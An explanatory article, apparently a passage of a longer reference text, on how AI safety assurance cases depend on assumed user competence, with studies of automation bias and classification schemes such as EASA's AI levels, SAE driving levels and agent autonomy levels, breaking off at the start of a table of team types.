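# Classifications of human-AI teaming and the user competence assumed in AI assurance arguments

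## Safety arguments and the people they rely on

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a required property in a stated setting. If the property is safety, engineers usually call it a safety case. The practice comes from industries such as aerospace, rail and nuclear power, and developers and regulators now apply it to artificial intelligence. Many of these arguments rely partly on a person, such as a doctor who checks the diagnosis, a pilot who can refuse a suggested route, or a driver who takes back the wheel. The system's safety then depends on what that person can do and on how the person and the machine divide the work. Researchers study such arrangements as human-AI teaming.

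A small experiment in Japan shows how much can depend on the person using the AI. Maehara, Ueno and colleagues (2025), in *The importance of clinical experience in AI-assisted corneal diagnosis*, asked 23 ophthalmologists to sort 60 photographs of inflamed corneas into infections and immune reactions. The distinction affects treatment because steroid drops calm an immune reaction but can make an infection worse. The doctors classified the photographs once alone and once with suggestions from CorneAI, an image classifier. CorneAI got all 60 right, so the researchers altered its output to be wrong on 30% of them, choosing cases that were hard to tell apart.

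On the photographs where the software gave false suggestions, the seven corneal specialists scored 60.3% alone and 53.2% with the software, a drop that could be due to chance in so small a group. Seven board-certified ophthalmologists who did not specialise in the cornea fell from 58.7% to 30.2%, and nine residents (doctors still in training) fell from 53.1% to 32.7%. With the software, both of these groups scored below the 50% expected from guessing between the two possible answers.

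The software was the same for everybody. A hospital could use these figures to argue that CorneAI is safe enough where a corneal specialist checks each suggestion. It could not use them for a clinic where residents check the suggestions, and still less for one where untrained staff do. Even the argument for specialists needs some care. Maehara and colleagues conclude that the false suggestions did not mislead the specialists, but seven doctors and a seven-point drop cannot establish that. The planted error rate was also about twice CorneAI's rate in a clinical setting, where it was right 86% of the time.

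Expertise does not always matter in this way. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, lists nine studies in which AI helped experts and non-experts about equally, six in which non-experts gained more and two in which experts did. But those studies compare overall benefit, which combines the effects of right and wrong suggestions. The Japanese doctors' accuracy over all 60 photographs hardly changed either, from 75.2% to 75.9%. An argument that relies on a person to catch the machine's errors needs that person's accuracy on the cases the machine got wrong.

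### The parts of the argument

A claim is a statement that the assurance case aims to support, such as "uncorrected errors stay below a given rate". Evidence consists of test results, measurements and other observations. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a rule that bridges the two. Large claims rest on smaller ones, forming a hierarchy (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024, *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*). The context specifies the setting in which the case should hold. An assumption is a statement that the argument relies on but the case does not prove.

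Here is a small case in full, for an imaginary hospital that wants to use a corneal classifier.

| Part | What the hospital writes |
|---|---|
| Context | The cornea clinic of one hospital, with one fixed version of the software. A doctor examines each photograph, sees the suggestion and makes the diagnosis. |
| Main claim | With the software, doctors in this clinic confuse infections and immune reactions no more often than they do without it. |
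| Subclaim 1 | The software is right on most of the clinic's photographs, and its right suggestions correct some of the doctors' mistakes. |
| Evidence for subclaim 1 | A trial on the clinic's past photographs, with laboratory results as the check. |
| Subclaim 2 | When the software is wrong, the doctor seldom gives up a correct diagnosis for its suggestion. |
| Evidence for subclaim 2 | A test with planted errors, which the clinic's corneal specialists took. |
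| Argument | The software adds a mistake only when a doctor drops a correct diagnosis for a wrong suggestion. The trial and the test together show that such mistakes are rarer than the ones the software removes. |
| Assumption | The doctor is a corneal specialist with enough time to examine the photograph. |

The last row is the one most likely to become false without anyone changing the document. Suppose the specialist goes on leave and a resident takes over the clinic. The software is as accurate as before, but the evidence for subclaim 2 is still about the specialist. The main claim may still be true, since the resident may be very good, but the hospital no longer has its reason for believing it.

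The end user is the person who works with the AI system in operation. The assumed user is the person whom the assurance case describes or implies, here the corneal specialist. The actual user is whoever uses the system in practice, here the resident. A user mismatch is a difference between the assumed and actual users that changes how well a safety claim is supported. Many differences, such as the resident being left-handed, don't change this and so are not mismatches.

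Bloomfield and Rushby count people among the things that engineers make assumptions about, and they think getting such assumptions right is often the hardest and most fault-prone part of building a system. One remedy is to look for problems deliberately. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from the British defence laboratory Dstl, recommends trying to make the system misbehave, and adds that a team which finds no negative evidence probably hasn't looked hard enough. Assumptions about users can be tested in the same way. The imaginary hospital could have given its residents the planted errors too, and learned in advance what would be lost if the rota changed.

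### Developers, hospitals, doctors and patients

The developer builds the system, the deploying organisation introduces it and decides who will use it, the end user works with it, and the affected person bears the consequences. For a corneal classifier, these would be a research group or company, a hospital, an ophthalmologist and a patient.

The developer often writes the assumption about the user, but the hospital controls the rota. Lee and colleagues treat the safety case as a document that developers, system owners, regulators and auditors share, so the people who can act on the assumption can at least see it. They also point out that an organisation may build its application on another company's language model, and that the supplier may update the model without notice. Unannounced changes can therefore affect the model as well as the staff.

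Developers do not always study the workplace closely enough to know who is there. Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025), in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, list workload, staffing levels, competency and skill mix among the factors that help or hinder people using such technology. They reviewed 22 research projects on the safety of AI and robots, in fields from farming to shipping. Only one, on AI in the Welsh ambulance service, had applied a method for understanding the wider work setting.

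A person who uses a phone to check a mole is both end user and affected person, with no hospital involved. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on AI skin diagnosis with 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. According to the university's own account, Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, explanations written by a language model raised the lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. The physicians' accuracy held steady even with bad advice. The comparison is loose, because the lay people had to tell melanomas from moles while the physicians had to choose among four other skin conditions. Still, a developer who tested such a product only on physicians would learn little about how well it works for the public.

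### Certificates, courses and skills

Competence is the ability to do a task to the required standard under real conditions. Training, qualifications and skills are each partial evidence of it. A certificate shows that its holder once met an organisation's standard, while a training record shows that the person took the course. A skill counts as demonstrated when somebody has watched the person do the task and measured the result.

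In the Japanese experiment, doctors with the same certificate differed in how well they coped with false suggestions from the software. Fourteen of the 23 doctors held general board certification, including the seven corneal specialists. When shown false suggestions, the specialists scored 53.2% and the other seven scored 30.2%. Working alone on the same photographs, the two groups had scored 60.3% and 58.7%, so an ordinary test of diagnosis would not have distinguished them either. The specialists were better at keeping to a correct diagnosis when the software suggested another, and only a test that included wrong suggestions could reveal this. It is unclear whether this ability came from specialising or from years of practice. The specialists had on average twice as many years of practice, though in groups this small that difference could also be due to chance.

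Completing a course is also poor evidence that users will catch an AI's errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% chose to, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That half scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Because their other three recommendations were sound, the average probably understates the harm that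 a wrong one did. The trial cannot show whether the course helped, because every physician had taken it.

Competence is also tied to particular equipment. Bloomfield and Rushby recall the January 1989 crash of a British Midland Boeing 737-400 near Kegworth, England, which involved no AI. A fan blade broke in the left engine and smoke filled the cabin. The pilots knew earlier models of the 737, in which smoke in the cabin pointed to the right engine, so they shut down the right engine and increased power on the left, although several instruments had correctly indicated the left engine. The damaged engine then failed, and 47 people died. A safety argument that described the crew only as experienced 737 pilots would have missed that their knowledge about smoke was correct for earlier models but not for this one.

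### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when other available information shows that it is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two kinds of resulting error, overlooking a problem because the system failed to flag it and acting on the system's incorrect advice. Researchers first described the tendency in aviation and later found it among doctors. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, uses a measure from earlier work that counts the cases in which someone abandons a correct first judgement for a wrong output. The count excludes mistakes that people would have made anyway.

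Experience reduces automation bias but does not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Bloomfield and Rushby write that people typically either ignore the automation or trust it completely. These figures look more graded than that, but they still count against a safety argument that relies only on an expert checking the output.

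The timing of the suggestion also matters. In the dermatology study, people who saw the AI's answer before forming their own view deferred to it more, and Columbia DBMI reports that this held for physicians as well. The Japanese ophthalmologists judged every photograph once before they saw any suggestion. This may have protected them somewhat, but a busy clinic is unlikely to arrange it. Assumptions about the user's competence are therefore partly assumptions about when the interface shows the suggestion and how much time the user has.

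### Tools and teammates

Much of the literature calls the AI a teammate. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) lists the usual features of a team, whose members depend on one another's work, pursue a common goal, and stay together for more than one interaction. A tool is something a person picks up, uses and puts down. The distinction is hard to apply in practice because it is unclear what it would mean for software to share a goal, or how a researcher would check that it did. Hughes and Habli find little in the common definitions to distinguish a teammate from a tool beyond somebody's perception that the AI is a teammate. Researchers have used the word "team" for a person and a face-recognition system deciding whom to let into a building, and for two people and an AI taking reconnaissance photographs on a flight. The label adds very little to a safety argument, because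 whether CorneAI is called a tool or a colleague, the reader still needs to know who makes the diagnosis and who notices when it is wrong.

Two questions apply to any assurance case that involves a person: what role the person has in the argument, and what must be true of them for the argument to hold. The answers depend on each other. A doctor who diagnoses before consulting the software needs to be good at diagnosis, while one who approves or rejects the software's proposals must also be able to resist a plausible wrong answer. Board certification did not guarantee that ability in Japan. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which classifies AI systems partly by how much authority the end user keeps, asks developers to answer both questions in writing.

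## Classifying AI systems by who decides and who can intervene

Engineers have ranked ways of dividing work between people and machines since at least 1978, when Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of MIT published *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely operated underwater vehicles. It contained a scale of ten levels. In the wording that later became standard, the scale runs roughly like this:

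| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help. The person decides and acts. |
| 2 | Lists all the options. |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few. |
| 4 | Recommends one option. |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves. |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time. |
| 7 | Acts, and always tells the person afterwards. |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person if asked. |
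| 9 | Acts, and tells the person only if its own program calls for it. |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person. |

The operator needs different abilities at different levels of the scale. At level 4, they have to judge a recommendation. At level 5, nothing happens until they approve, so distraction only causes a delay, but at level 6 the action goes ahead if they are too distracted to stop it. From level 7 on, they can only undo or repair what the computer has done, if they learn of it at all.

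The scale deals mainly with choosing and acting, so it is of little use for classifying a machine that only gathers or interprets data, as many AI systems do. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens filled this gap in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000) by dividing automation into four functions that match stages of human thinking: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting on the decision. A designer can automate each function to a different degree. The corneal classifier in the Japanese experiment, for instance, analysed photographs and offered a diagnosis but had no part in treatment. The three researchers wanted designers to consider first how each choice would affect people's workload, awareness, complacency and skills, and then how reliable the automation was and what consequences its errors would have.

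### EASA's levels

EASA built its own scheme on these four functions. It appears in *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (second issue, March 2024), a concept paper covering aircraft, air traffic control, maintenance, training and airports. A system's AI level depends on the function it performs and the authority the end user keeps. Authority here means the ability to make decisions without the other team member's approval.

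| AI level | Function of the AI system | Authority of the end user |
|---|---|---|
| 1A: human augmentation | Support for acquiring or analysing information | Full |
| 1B: human assistance | Support for decision-making | Full |
| 2A: human-AI cooperation | Directed decision and automatic action | Full |
| 2B: human-AI collaboration | Supervised automatic decision and action | Partial |
| 3A: safeguarded advanced automation | Safeguarded automatic decision and action | Limited, upon alerting |
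| 3B: non-supervised advanced automation | Non-supervised automatic decision and action | Not applicable |

From Level 2A upwards, each level has its own mode of human control:

- **Directed:** the end user can check every decision and intervene in every action.
- **Supervised:** the end user can still intervene in every action, but the system takes some decisions with relative independence, and both sides keep a shared picture of the situation.
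- **Safeguarded:** the end user oversees the system and, after an alert, can override selected decisions and actions where safety or security requires it.
- **Non-supervised:** no end user takes part, so nobody can override anything.

The user keeps full authority at Levels 1A, 1B and 2A, whether the system draws a map or lands the aircraft. "Full" describes what users are allowed to decide, not how well they decide. The corneal classifier would probably count as Level 1B if EASA's scheme applied to hospitals, because it supported a diagnosis that the doctor then made. The residents in that experiment had full authority over every diagnosis and still did worse than guessing when the software was wrong.

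EASA distinguishes Levels 2A and 2B partly by whose goal the work serves. In cooperation (2A), the system helps the end user reach their own goal, and the designers set the division of tasks in advance. The system reports what it is doing, but the user and system need not share an understanding of the situation, and communication is not central. In collaboration (2B), the user and system pursue a shared goal and can redivide the tasks as they work, so communication becomes essential. EASA adds that software has a "situation representation" rather than awareness, and that the agency refers to shared awareness only for ease of reading.

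The difference between levels 2A and 2B is easier to check in terms of tasks. EASA uses "allocation scheme" for all the tasks that either side may receive and "allocation pattern" for who has which task at a given moment. A system that manages altitude might control flaps, thrust, attitude and speed during the initial climb, but only speed in cruise. The scheme is fixed at both levels. The designers also fix the patterns at 2A, but the pattern can change in response to events at 2B. In EASA's example of collaboration, the pilot and the system descend the aircraft together. The system handles speed with the throttles and airbrakes, while the pilot handles attitude and trim and leaves the throttles alone.

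This demands more of the user. A pilot at Level 2B has to know at each moment which tasks are theirs and notice if a task has passed between them and the AI, whereas a pilot at Level 2A can learn how the work is divided while still on the ground.

### Where one level ends and the next begins

A system that only organises, predicts or combines information belongs at 1A. If it also helps the user choose between courses of action, it belongs at 1B, even if there are just two options, such as accepting or amending a suggested radio frequency.

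At level 2A, unlike 1B, the system can decide and act automatically. EASA's example is a system that continues the landing at decision height, where the pilots must climb away unless they can see the runway. The pilots can still overrule the system and climb away. Level 2A also includes systems that carry out the user's decisions, such as an assistant that configures the aircraft for its approach.

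EASA's wording is not quite consistent. In its overview, the end user carries out all actions at Level 1, but a later note allows automatic action at that level, depending on the planned operation, and calls it irrelevant to the classification. For an assistant that retunes the radio when the pilot presses "accept", the later note points to 1B, but the description of 2A fits too. EASA's rule is that an applicant in doubt should assume the higher level.

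A system moves from 2A to 2B when it takes over some decision-making authority, shares an understanding of the situation with the user and can reallocate tasks in real time. EASA imagines a reduced-crew aircraft in which the pilot and a virtual co-pilot revise their plans by talking in ordinary language.

Throughout Level 2, the user must be able to intervene in every decision or action. At 3A, they can override the system only where safety requires it. For example, an operator watching a fleet of drones can end one drone's flight after an alert. The 2024 paper separates 3A from 3B only by whether an end user is in the loop, and leaves the details for later guidance.

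Three further rules apply to the classification. Applicants classify only the system that contains machine learning, and leave out tasks done by people alone or by conventional subsystems. They look at high-level tasks rather than every internal step. If several levels apply, they use the highest one, taking into account the system's full capability.

The second rule helps prevent a system from being classified at too high a level. A program that recognises runways makes thousands of small choices about which pixels belong to an edge, and no pilot supervises any of them. Classifying those choices separately could place a simple display at level 3B. EASA warns that dividing a system this finely may inflate its level because it counts functions that the user was never supposed to oversee.

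The highest-level rule also explains why the AI level stays fixed in operation, whereas an automation level can change during a flight, for instance when equipment fails or the pilot switches to another mode. The AI level helps determine which of EASA's objectives the developer has to meet. The developer needs to know this before the aircraft flies, so the level cannot depend on whether the pilot switches off the automatic mode.

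### A landing assistant, step by step

Suppose a company builds a landing assistant for an airliner with two pilots. A neural network finds the runway in camera images. The assistant outlines the runway on a display and recommends whether to land or go around. It also has an automatic mode, in which it makes that decision and flies the manoeuvre.

The company first identifies the end users, who are the two pilots. Their goal is a safe landing, and their high-level task is to decide at decision height whether to continue, then fly the landing or the go-around. EASA also wants to know what expertise the company expects of the pilots.

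The company next defines the system's boundaries. The system includes the camera, the neural network and the software that uses the network's output. It excludes the landing gear because the pilots lower it themselves in this aircraft. The company then writes a concept of operations, which describes the system's users, tasks, operating conditions and division of work. EASA expects this document to cover degraded modes as well as normal flight, so the company also describes what the pilots do when rain blurs the camera's image.

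The runway outline is information analysis, which is Level 1A in the table. The recommendation supports a decision, which is Level 1B. The automatic mode is Level 2A because it decides and acts while the pilots can check and override it at any moment. It is not Level 2B because the designers have fixed in advance who does what, and the assistant cannot renegotiate this. The system as a whole takes the highest of these levels, so it is Level 2A, even at an airline whose pilots rarely use the automatic mode.

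Small design changes would alter the classification. If the assistant could offer to take over speed in gusty wind while the pilot kept control of attitude, and the two could revise this arrangement on the way down, the system would be 2B. If a supervisor on the ground could step in only after an alert, it would be 3A.

The level can also depend on where the company draws the boundary of the system. Suppose a conventional autopilot flies the aircraft and the neural network only locates the runway. The company might draw the boundary around the network and claim Level 1A. EASA asks for "adequate justifications" and favours the higher level in cases of doubt, but a reader of the safety case should still check where the boundary lies before relying on the claimed level.

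After this exercise, the company knows that its pilots can intervene at any time, but it does not yet know whether they would notice that the outline is around a taxiway, or how many seconds they would need. The system would be Level 2A both for a captain with 20 years of manual landings and for a first officer who has nearly always let the aircraft land itself.

Developers can also misread the scheme. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) describes HaGen, a tool that uses a language model to propose hazard scenarios from aviation incident reports. Its developers place it at Level 1A because experts review, classify and accept every output before it enters any document that matters for certification. That is a good reason for Level 1, since the tool decides nothing, but the choice between 1A and 1B depends on whether the tool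 supports a decision. An analyst who accepts or rejects a proposed hazard is doing something close to EASA's own 1B example, in which a pilot accepts or amends a suggested frequency. Analysts can also reject a bad scenario more easily than they can spot a missing one, a limit of expert review that neither level accounts for.

### Proposals since 2024

EASA has since put forward two documents that build on the 2024 scheme. The first, NPA 2025-07, is a notice of proposed amendment, which EASA uses to consult on new rules. According to EASA (2026), a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, the notice came out on 10 November 2025 and proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. The rulemaking is based on the 2024 concept paper, according to its terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*.

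The proposal therefore continues the earlier scheme more than it replaces it. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that it covers Levels 1 and 2 and provides a general framework, and that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would build this framework into the rules for particular areas of aviation. The proposal's importance for classification is legal, because specifications adopted through rulemaking would have a formal place in approval, whereas the concept paper offers guidance and expressly sets no definitive requirements.

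EASA published proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. EASA (2026) announced that this issue extends the technical guidance to Level 3, where the end user may be remote or absent during the operation. The 2024 paper defined Levels 3A and 3B but gave developers no guidance on how to meet them. In that paper, EASA also warned that accountability, which it considered unchanged at Levels 1 and 2, would need separate thought at Level 3.

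EASA's scheme now also has a Level 0, which EASA's conference paper describes as AI that acquires and analyses information without direct interaction with an end user and without a link to decision-making. The 2024 table started at 1A and did not cover such systems. A Level 0 system has no end user whose competence an argument could rely on, so it is important that the system also has no link to decision-making. If a program sorts maintenance reports overnight and an engineer uses the sorted list to choose which aircraft to inspect first, the program is linked to a decision and does not meet that condition.

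The name of Level 2 has also changed. The 2024 paper called the whole level "human-AI teaming", while the conference paper calls it "human-AI cooperation or collaboration". An unsigned essay, mefby's *easa ai concept paper*, describes human-AI teaming as another name for 2B alone. If the final text keeps that usage, "teaming" in a safety case will mean different things depending on which issue its writers followed.

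In September 2026 EASA still described both documents as proposals. That month Ryan (2026) also reported, in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, that the agency was moving towards domain-specific requirements. The March 2024 table was therefore still the latest version EASA had issued that was not a proposal. A developer who used it for a Level 3 system had a label for the system but no settled guidance to go with it.

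### A nuclear scheme

Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy report for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, proposes four levels of autonomy. At the first two, "information" and "advice", the AI takes no action. At "limited control", it can make simple decisions within a narrow range, such as adjusting one valve, while an operator can intervene or veto. At "full autonomy", it plans complex sequences of actions across several connected systems, probably with little oversight.

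According to Adelard's report, an operator who receives information from an AI system at the lower levels needs the time, experience and knowledge to recognise when the system is wrong. Omissions and bias are harder to detect than plain errors. The report also notes that one reason to introduce AI may be to handle more work or to employ less skilled and cheaper operators. A plant could then rely on human checking while removing the people best able to do it.

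Advice is harder to check than information. An operator can often look up a temperature reading elsewhere, but it is harder to work out why a system recommends shutting down a pump. The operator has to judge how much to rely on the advice, and can rely on it too much or too little. Some people trust a system in difficult cases because it did well in easy ones. Others see it fail at something simple, or hear too many false alarms, and ignore it when it is right.

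Limited control requires an operator who can spot a bad action and stop it in time. The narrow range of outputs helps, because engineers can list many of the ways a single valve setting might be wrong. They cannot do this for full autonomy. Without a way to tell in advance whether a planned sequence of actions is correct, a monitor can only react once the plant has entered an unsafe state. Adelard therefore recommends that assurance methods address the levels up to limited control before full autonomy. It expects that in most realistic nuclear uses a person will approve all decisions or the key ones.

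The level itself contains none of this detail about operators. The names "information" and "advice" don't indicate whether the operator could do the task without the AI. Elsewhere in the report, Adelard treats this ability as something operators must, in a sense, have. A system that EASA might place at Level 0 could still require someone competent to read its output. For example, if an AI system with no control over the plant analyses logs, an operator will still interpret the results and has to know that an AI produced them.

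### Driving levels

The best-known scheme of this kind is for cars. SAE International, an engineering standards body, first published its standard J3016 in 2014 and has revised it several times. The standard defines six levels. At Level 0 the driver does all the sustained driving, though the car may warn or brake in an emergency. At Level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it helps with both, but the driver must supervise throughout. At Level 3 the system does all the driving in certain conditions, and the person must take over when prompted. Within the conditions it was built for, a Level 4 system can bring the car to a safe stop without a person's help. A Level 5 system can drive wherever a human driver reasonably could.

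Levels 2 and 3 imply different kinds of competence. A Level 2 driver has to keep paying attention while the car steers and controls its speed. A Level 3 driver may look away, but must remain able to drive and ready to take over on request, which means quickly working out an unfamiliar traffic situation. Someone may be good at one of these tasks and bad at the other. A Level 4 car needs no driver within its operating limits, so the person inside can be a passenger who has never learnt to drive.

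The standard does not specify how practised the Level 3 driver should be, or how many seconds a particular driver needs to take over. In ordinary traffic, the implicit requirement is a driving licence, and the driving test does not usually include taking over from an automated system. SAE calls its levels descriptive, and they express what the designers intended the system and its user to do, so a Level 3 label is not evidence that real users can do what it requires of them.

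SAE also differs from EASA in that its level belongs to the driving feature in use, so the level can change during a journey. A car with Level 3 for slow motorway traffic may operate at Level 2 when the road clears and at Level 0 in a village. This describes the driver's job at any moment more accurately, but the driver has to know which job they currently have, and a single SAE number for the whole car would hide the changes. EASA's fixed level avoids confusion about what a developer must prove, but it describes less of what the pilot is doing at a given moment.

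### Levels for AI agents

Software agents, which use tools such as a web browser to carry out multi-step tasks, have no obvious equivalent of a cockpit or a steering wheel. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. It does not prescribe the user's competence, so the last column below is inferred from the roles.

| Level | User's role | Division of work | What the user would need to do well |
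|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user leads and calls on the agent for help. | Plan the task and judge each piece of help. |
| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent both plan and work, and the user can take over. | Do parts of the task and follow the agent's parts. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for expertise or preferences. | Answer questions correctly, with enough context. |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only at certain points, such as a risky step. | Recognise a bad request after long periods without involvement. |
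| 5 | Observer | The agent works alone. The user can watch and stop it. | Notice trouble in the records and stop the agent in time. |

These names describe the person better than a label like "2A" does. They also show that doing less does not necessarily require less knowledge. An approver may see one request after an agent has worked for three hours, and has to judge that step without having followed the reasoning behind it. An operator who made each choice along the way would know much more about the situation.

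The role still doesn't specify what the person must know about the subject. An approver at Level 4 needs to know when they want to eat if the agent is booking a restaurant, but needs to understand databases, the hospital's procedures and what the agent has already altered if it is changing a hospital's patient database.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from how capable the agent is. A developer can make a very capable agent consult the user often, or let a less capable one run on its own. They propose certificates that would set the maximum level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its capabilities and surroundings. This resembles EASA's rule that the highest level counts. A maximum is an incomplete guide to the user's competence, since the same person may collaborate with an agent in the morning and approve its requests in the afternoon.

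### Objections to levels

In 2012 the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Department of Defense, recommended in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* that the department abandon levels of autonomy. The board objected that the levels drew attention to the computer and away from its collaboration with the operator. It also objected that they implied a vehicle would work at one level for an entire mission, although in practice different functions need different amounts of human control at different times.

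EASA's scheme is open to part of this criticism. Two Level 1B systems may have nothing in common except that both support a decision. One suggests a radio frequency, which a pilot can compare with a chart, and another might recommend a diversion in bad weather when fuel is low. The pilot needs more knowledge and has less time to judge the second suggestion, and errors in it are more dangerous. The level reflects none of these differences. The order of the levels also partly reflects expectations about the market, because EASA based its three broad levels on industry forecasts in which companies start with assistance, move on to teaming and then seek more autonomy.

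A fixed level can be especially misleading when a user's role changes under pressure. EASA notes that a user at Level 3A, who normally steps in only after an alert, may return to partial or full authority depending on events. They could spend months watching a screen and then have to take over a task they have not practised much recently. The highest level describes the system at its most independent, but the user's work may be hardest when the system has failed and is doing very little.

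One answer is to attach more conditions to each level. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) proposes six levels for robots, from T0 to T5, and limits every claim to the system, task, body, operating domain, authority structure and evidence for which the robot's developers have established it. At the lower levels, the argument may still depend on a person stepping in promptly. At higher levels, the robot must handle a defined set of foreseeable failures without an immediate human response. A T3 rating for stacking boxes in one warehouse would not carry over to work in a hospital corridor. This answers much of the objection about context, but only for readers who check the conditions as well as the number, which a buyer told only "T3" cannot do.

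Defenders of a fixed level can reply that it was never meant to describe the work in full. EASA says the level's purpose is "merely to provide a generic and consistent reference" across aviation. It uses the level to adjust how much a developer has to show, which nobody could administer if every application had its own scale. For example, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides by David Waller of EASA, marks some ethics objectives as applying from Level 1 upwards and others only from Level 2.

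Besides the AI level, EASA assigns assurance levels according to how serious a failure would be. For systems trained on labelled examples, it will initially reject airborne applications whose AI components include items at level A or B, the two most demanding. An information display can therefore face stricter treatment than a system that acts by itself, if only the display's errors could bring down an aircraft. In its 2026 conference paper, EASA likewise ties the assurance effort to the safety risk and the degree of reliance on the AI. A tool may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its outputs.

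This reply is convincing about how much evidence to require, but less so about what kind. It makes sense to require more evidence for a system that acts than for one that only displays information, and a stable category lets the regulator and developer agree on this early. But "fully and independently verifies" assumes a person or process able to do so, and assigning an AI level does not show that one exists. EASA itself tells authorities that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests they ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. To answer, they would have to read the concept of operations and find out which tasks the pilot has when the camera fails, how long the pilot has to act, and when the pilot last practised.

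## Classifying human-AI teams by how their members depend on one another

Users can have the same authority over two AI systems but work with them in very different ways. A doctor who uses CorneAI sees one suggestion per photograph and then makes the diagnosis. In a simulated hostage rescue by Schwalb and colleagues, which Hughes and Habli include in their review of human-AI teams, an AI flies a drone over the area, detects hostages and marks the map, while a person carries out the rescues and can take over the drone at any time. The doctor and the rescuer both have the final say, but the doctor depends on the software at a single point, so a wrong suggestion affects one diagnosis. The rescuer and the drone keep reacting to each other, so a hostage the drone misses early on can distort later decisions about where to search.

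EASA's distinction between cooperation and collaboration covers part of this difference, because it concerns whether the person and the system can redivide their tasks. Team psychology has more terms for describing it. Psychologists had produced many classifications of human teams by 2011, when Jessica Wildman and colleagues merged them into one. They found that the supposedly separate classes in many earlier schemes overlapped, and that some of the best-known schemes described only the tasks, according to Social Science Space's *Task Types and Team-Level Attributes* (2011). Hughes and Habli apply the merged scheme to teams that include AI.

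Tasks alone do not distinguish teams well. The merged scheme has seven kinds of task, including advising others, physical action, and solving problems that have a definite answer. Scoring goals in a video game with an AI and flying an aircraft with one fall into the same categories, because both combine physical action with two kinds of problem-solving. Hughes and Habli therefore sort teams by characteristics of the team as a whole.

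### Six characteristics of a team

| Characteristic | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Task interdependence | **Pooled:** members contribute separately. **Sequential:** one member must act before another can. **Reciprocal:** members go back and forth, two at a time. **Intensive:** all members work together as a unit. |
| Role structure | **Functional:** roles need different expertise, so members cannot swap. **Divisional:** members do different parts of the task, but each could do any part. |
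| Leadership | **External manager:** someone outside the team leads. **Designated:** one member leads throughout. **Temporary:** members take turns. **Distributed:** several members lead at once. |
| Communication | **Hub-and-wheel:** messages go through a central member. **Chain:** messages go up and down a hierarchy. **Star:** everyone communicates freely. |
| Physical distribution | Colocated, distributed or mixed. |
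| Life span | **Ad hoc:** the team forms for one event and then disbands. **Long term:** the team continues. |

Interdependence is pooled among salespeople whose separate sales add up to a branch's total, sequential among workers on an assembly line, reciprocal between a writer and an editor who exchange drafts, and intensive in a hospital team resuscitating a patient. These differences matter to a safety argument because they affect how an error spreads. In a sequential team, the last person to act may be the only one who can catch the error. Several members of an intensive team could catch it, but each may assume that someone else has.

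Role structure concerns what members are able to do, regardless of what they are doing at the time. Roles are divisional if members can do each other's jobs, as with two pilots who take turns flying and operating the radio, and functional if they can't, as with a surgeon and an anaesthetist.

The last two characteristics are awkward to apply to software. An AI has no obvious location apart from the computer it runs on, and an hour-long experiment cannot show how long a team would stay together. Hughes and Habli counted a team as colocated if the person and the AI shared a room or a simulated environment, and judged its life span by whether the real task would be a one-off or part of a continuing job. They then grouped the studies using only the first four characteristics.

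### The experiments and the five types

Hughes and Habli searched three databases for papers published before April 2025 that used the phrase "human-AI team" or a variant such as "human-AI teaming". They found 552 items, which fell to 366 after they removed duplicates, books and similar material. Screening for papers that had the phrase in the title or keywords, were on the topic and were available left 252. Of these, 111 used the phrase only to refer to the performance of some system containing people and AI, and did not describe the arrangement further. A safety case that cites such a paper cannot establish what kind of team its evidence is about. After also excluding papers about building AI systems, they had 119 papers, 57 of them experimental. Four of those experiments involved no AI, which left 53 papers. One contained two studies, so the final sample was 54 studies.

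Five combinations of the four characteristics occurred at least three times:

| Team type | Studies | Members | Interdependence | Roles | Leadership and communication | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
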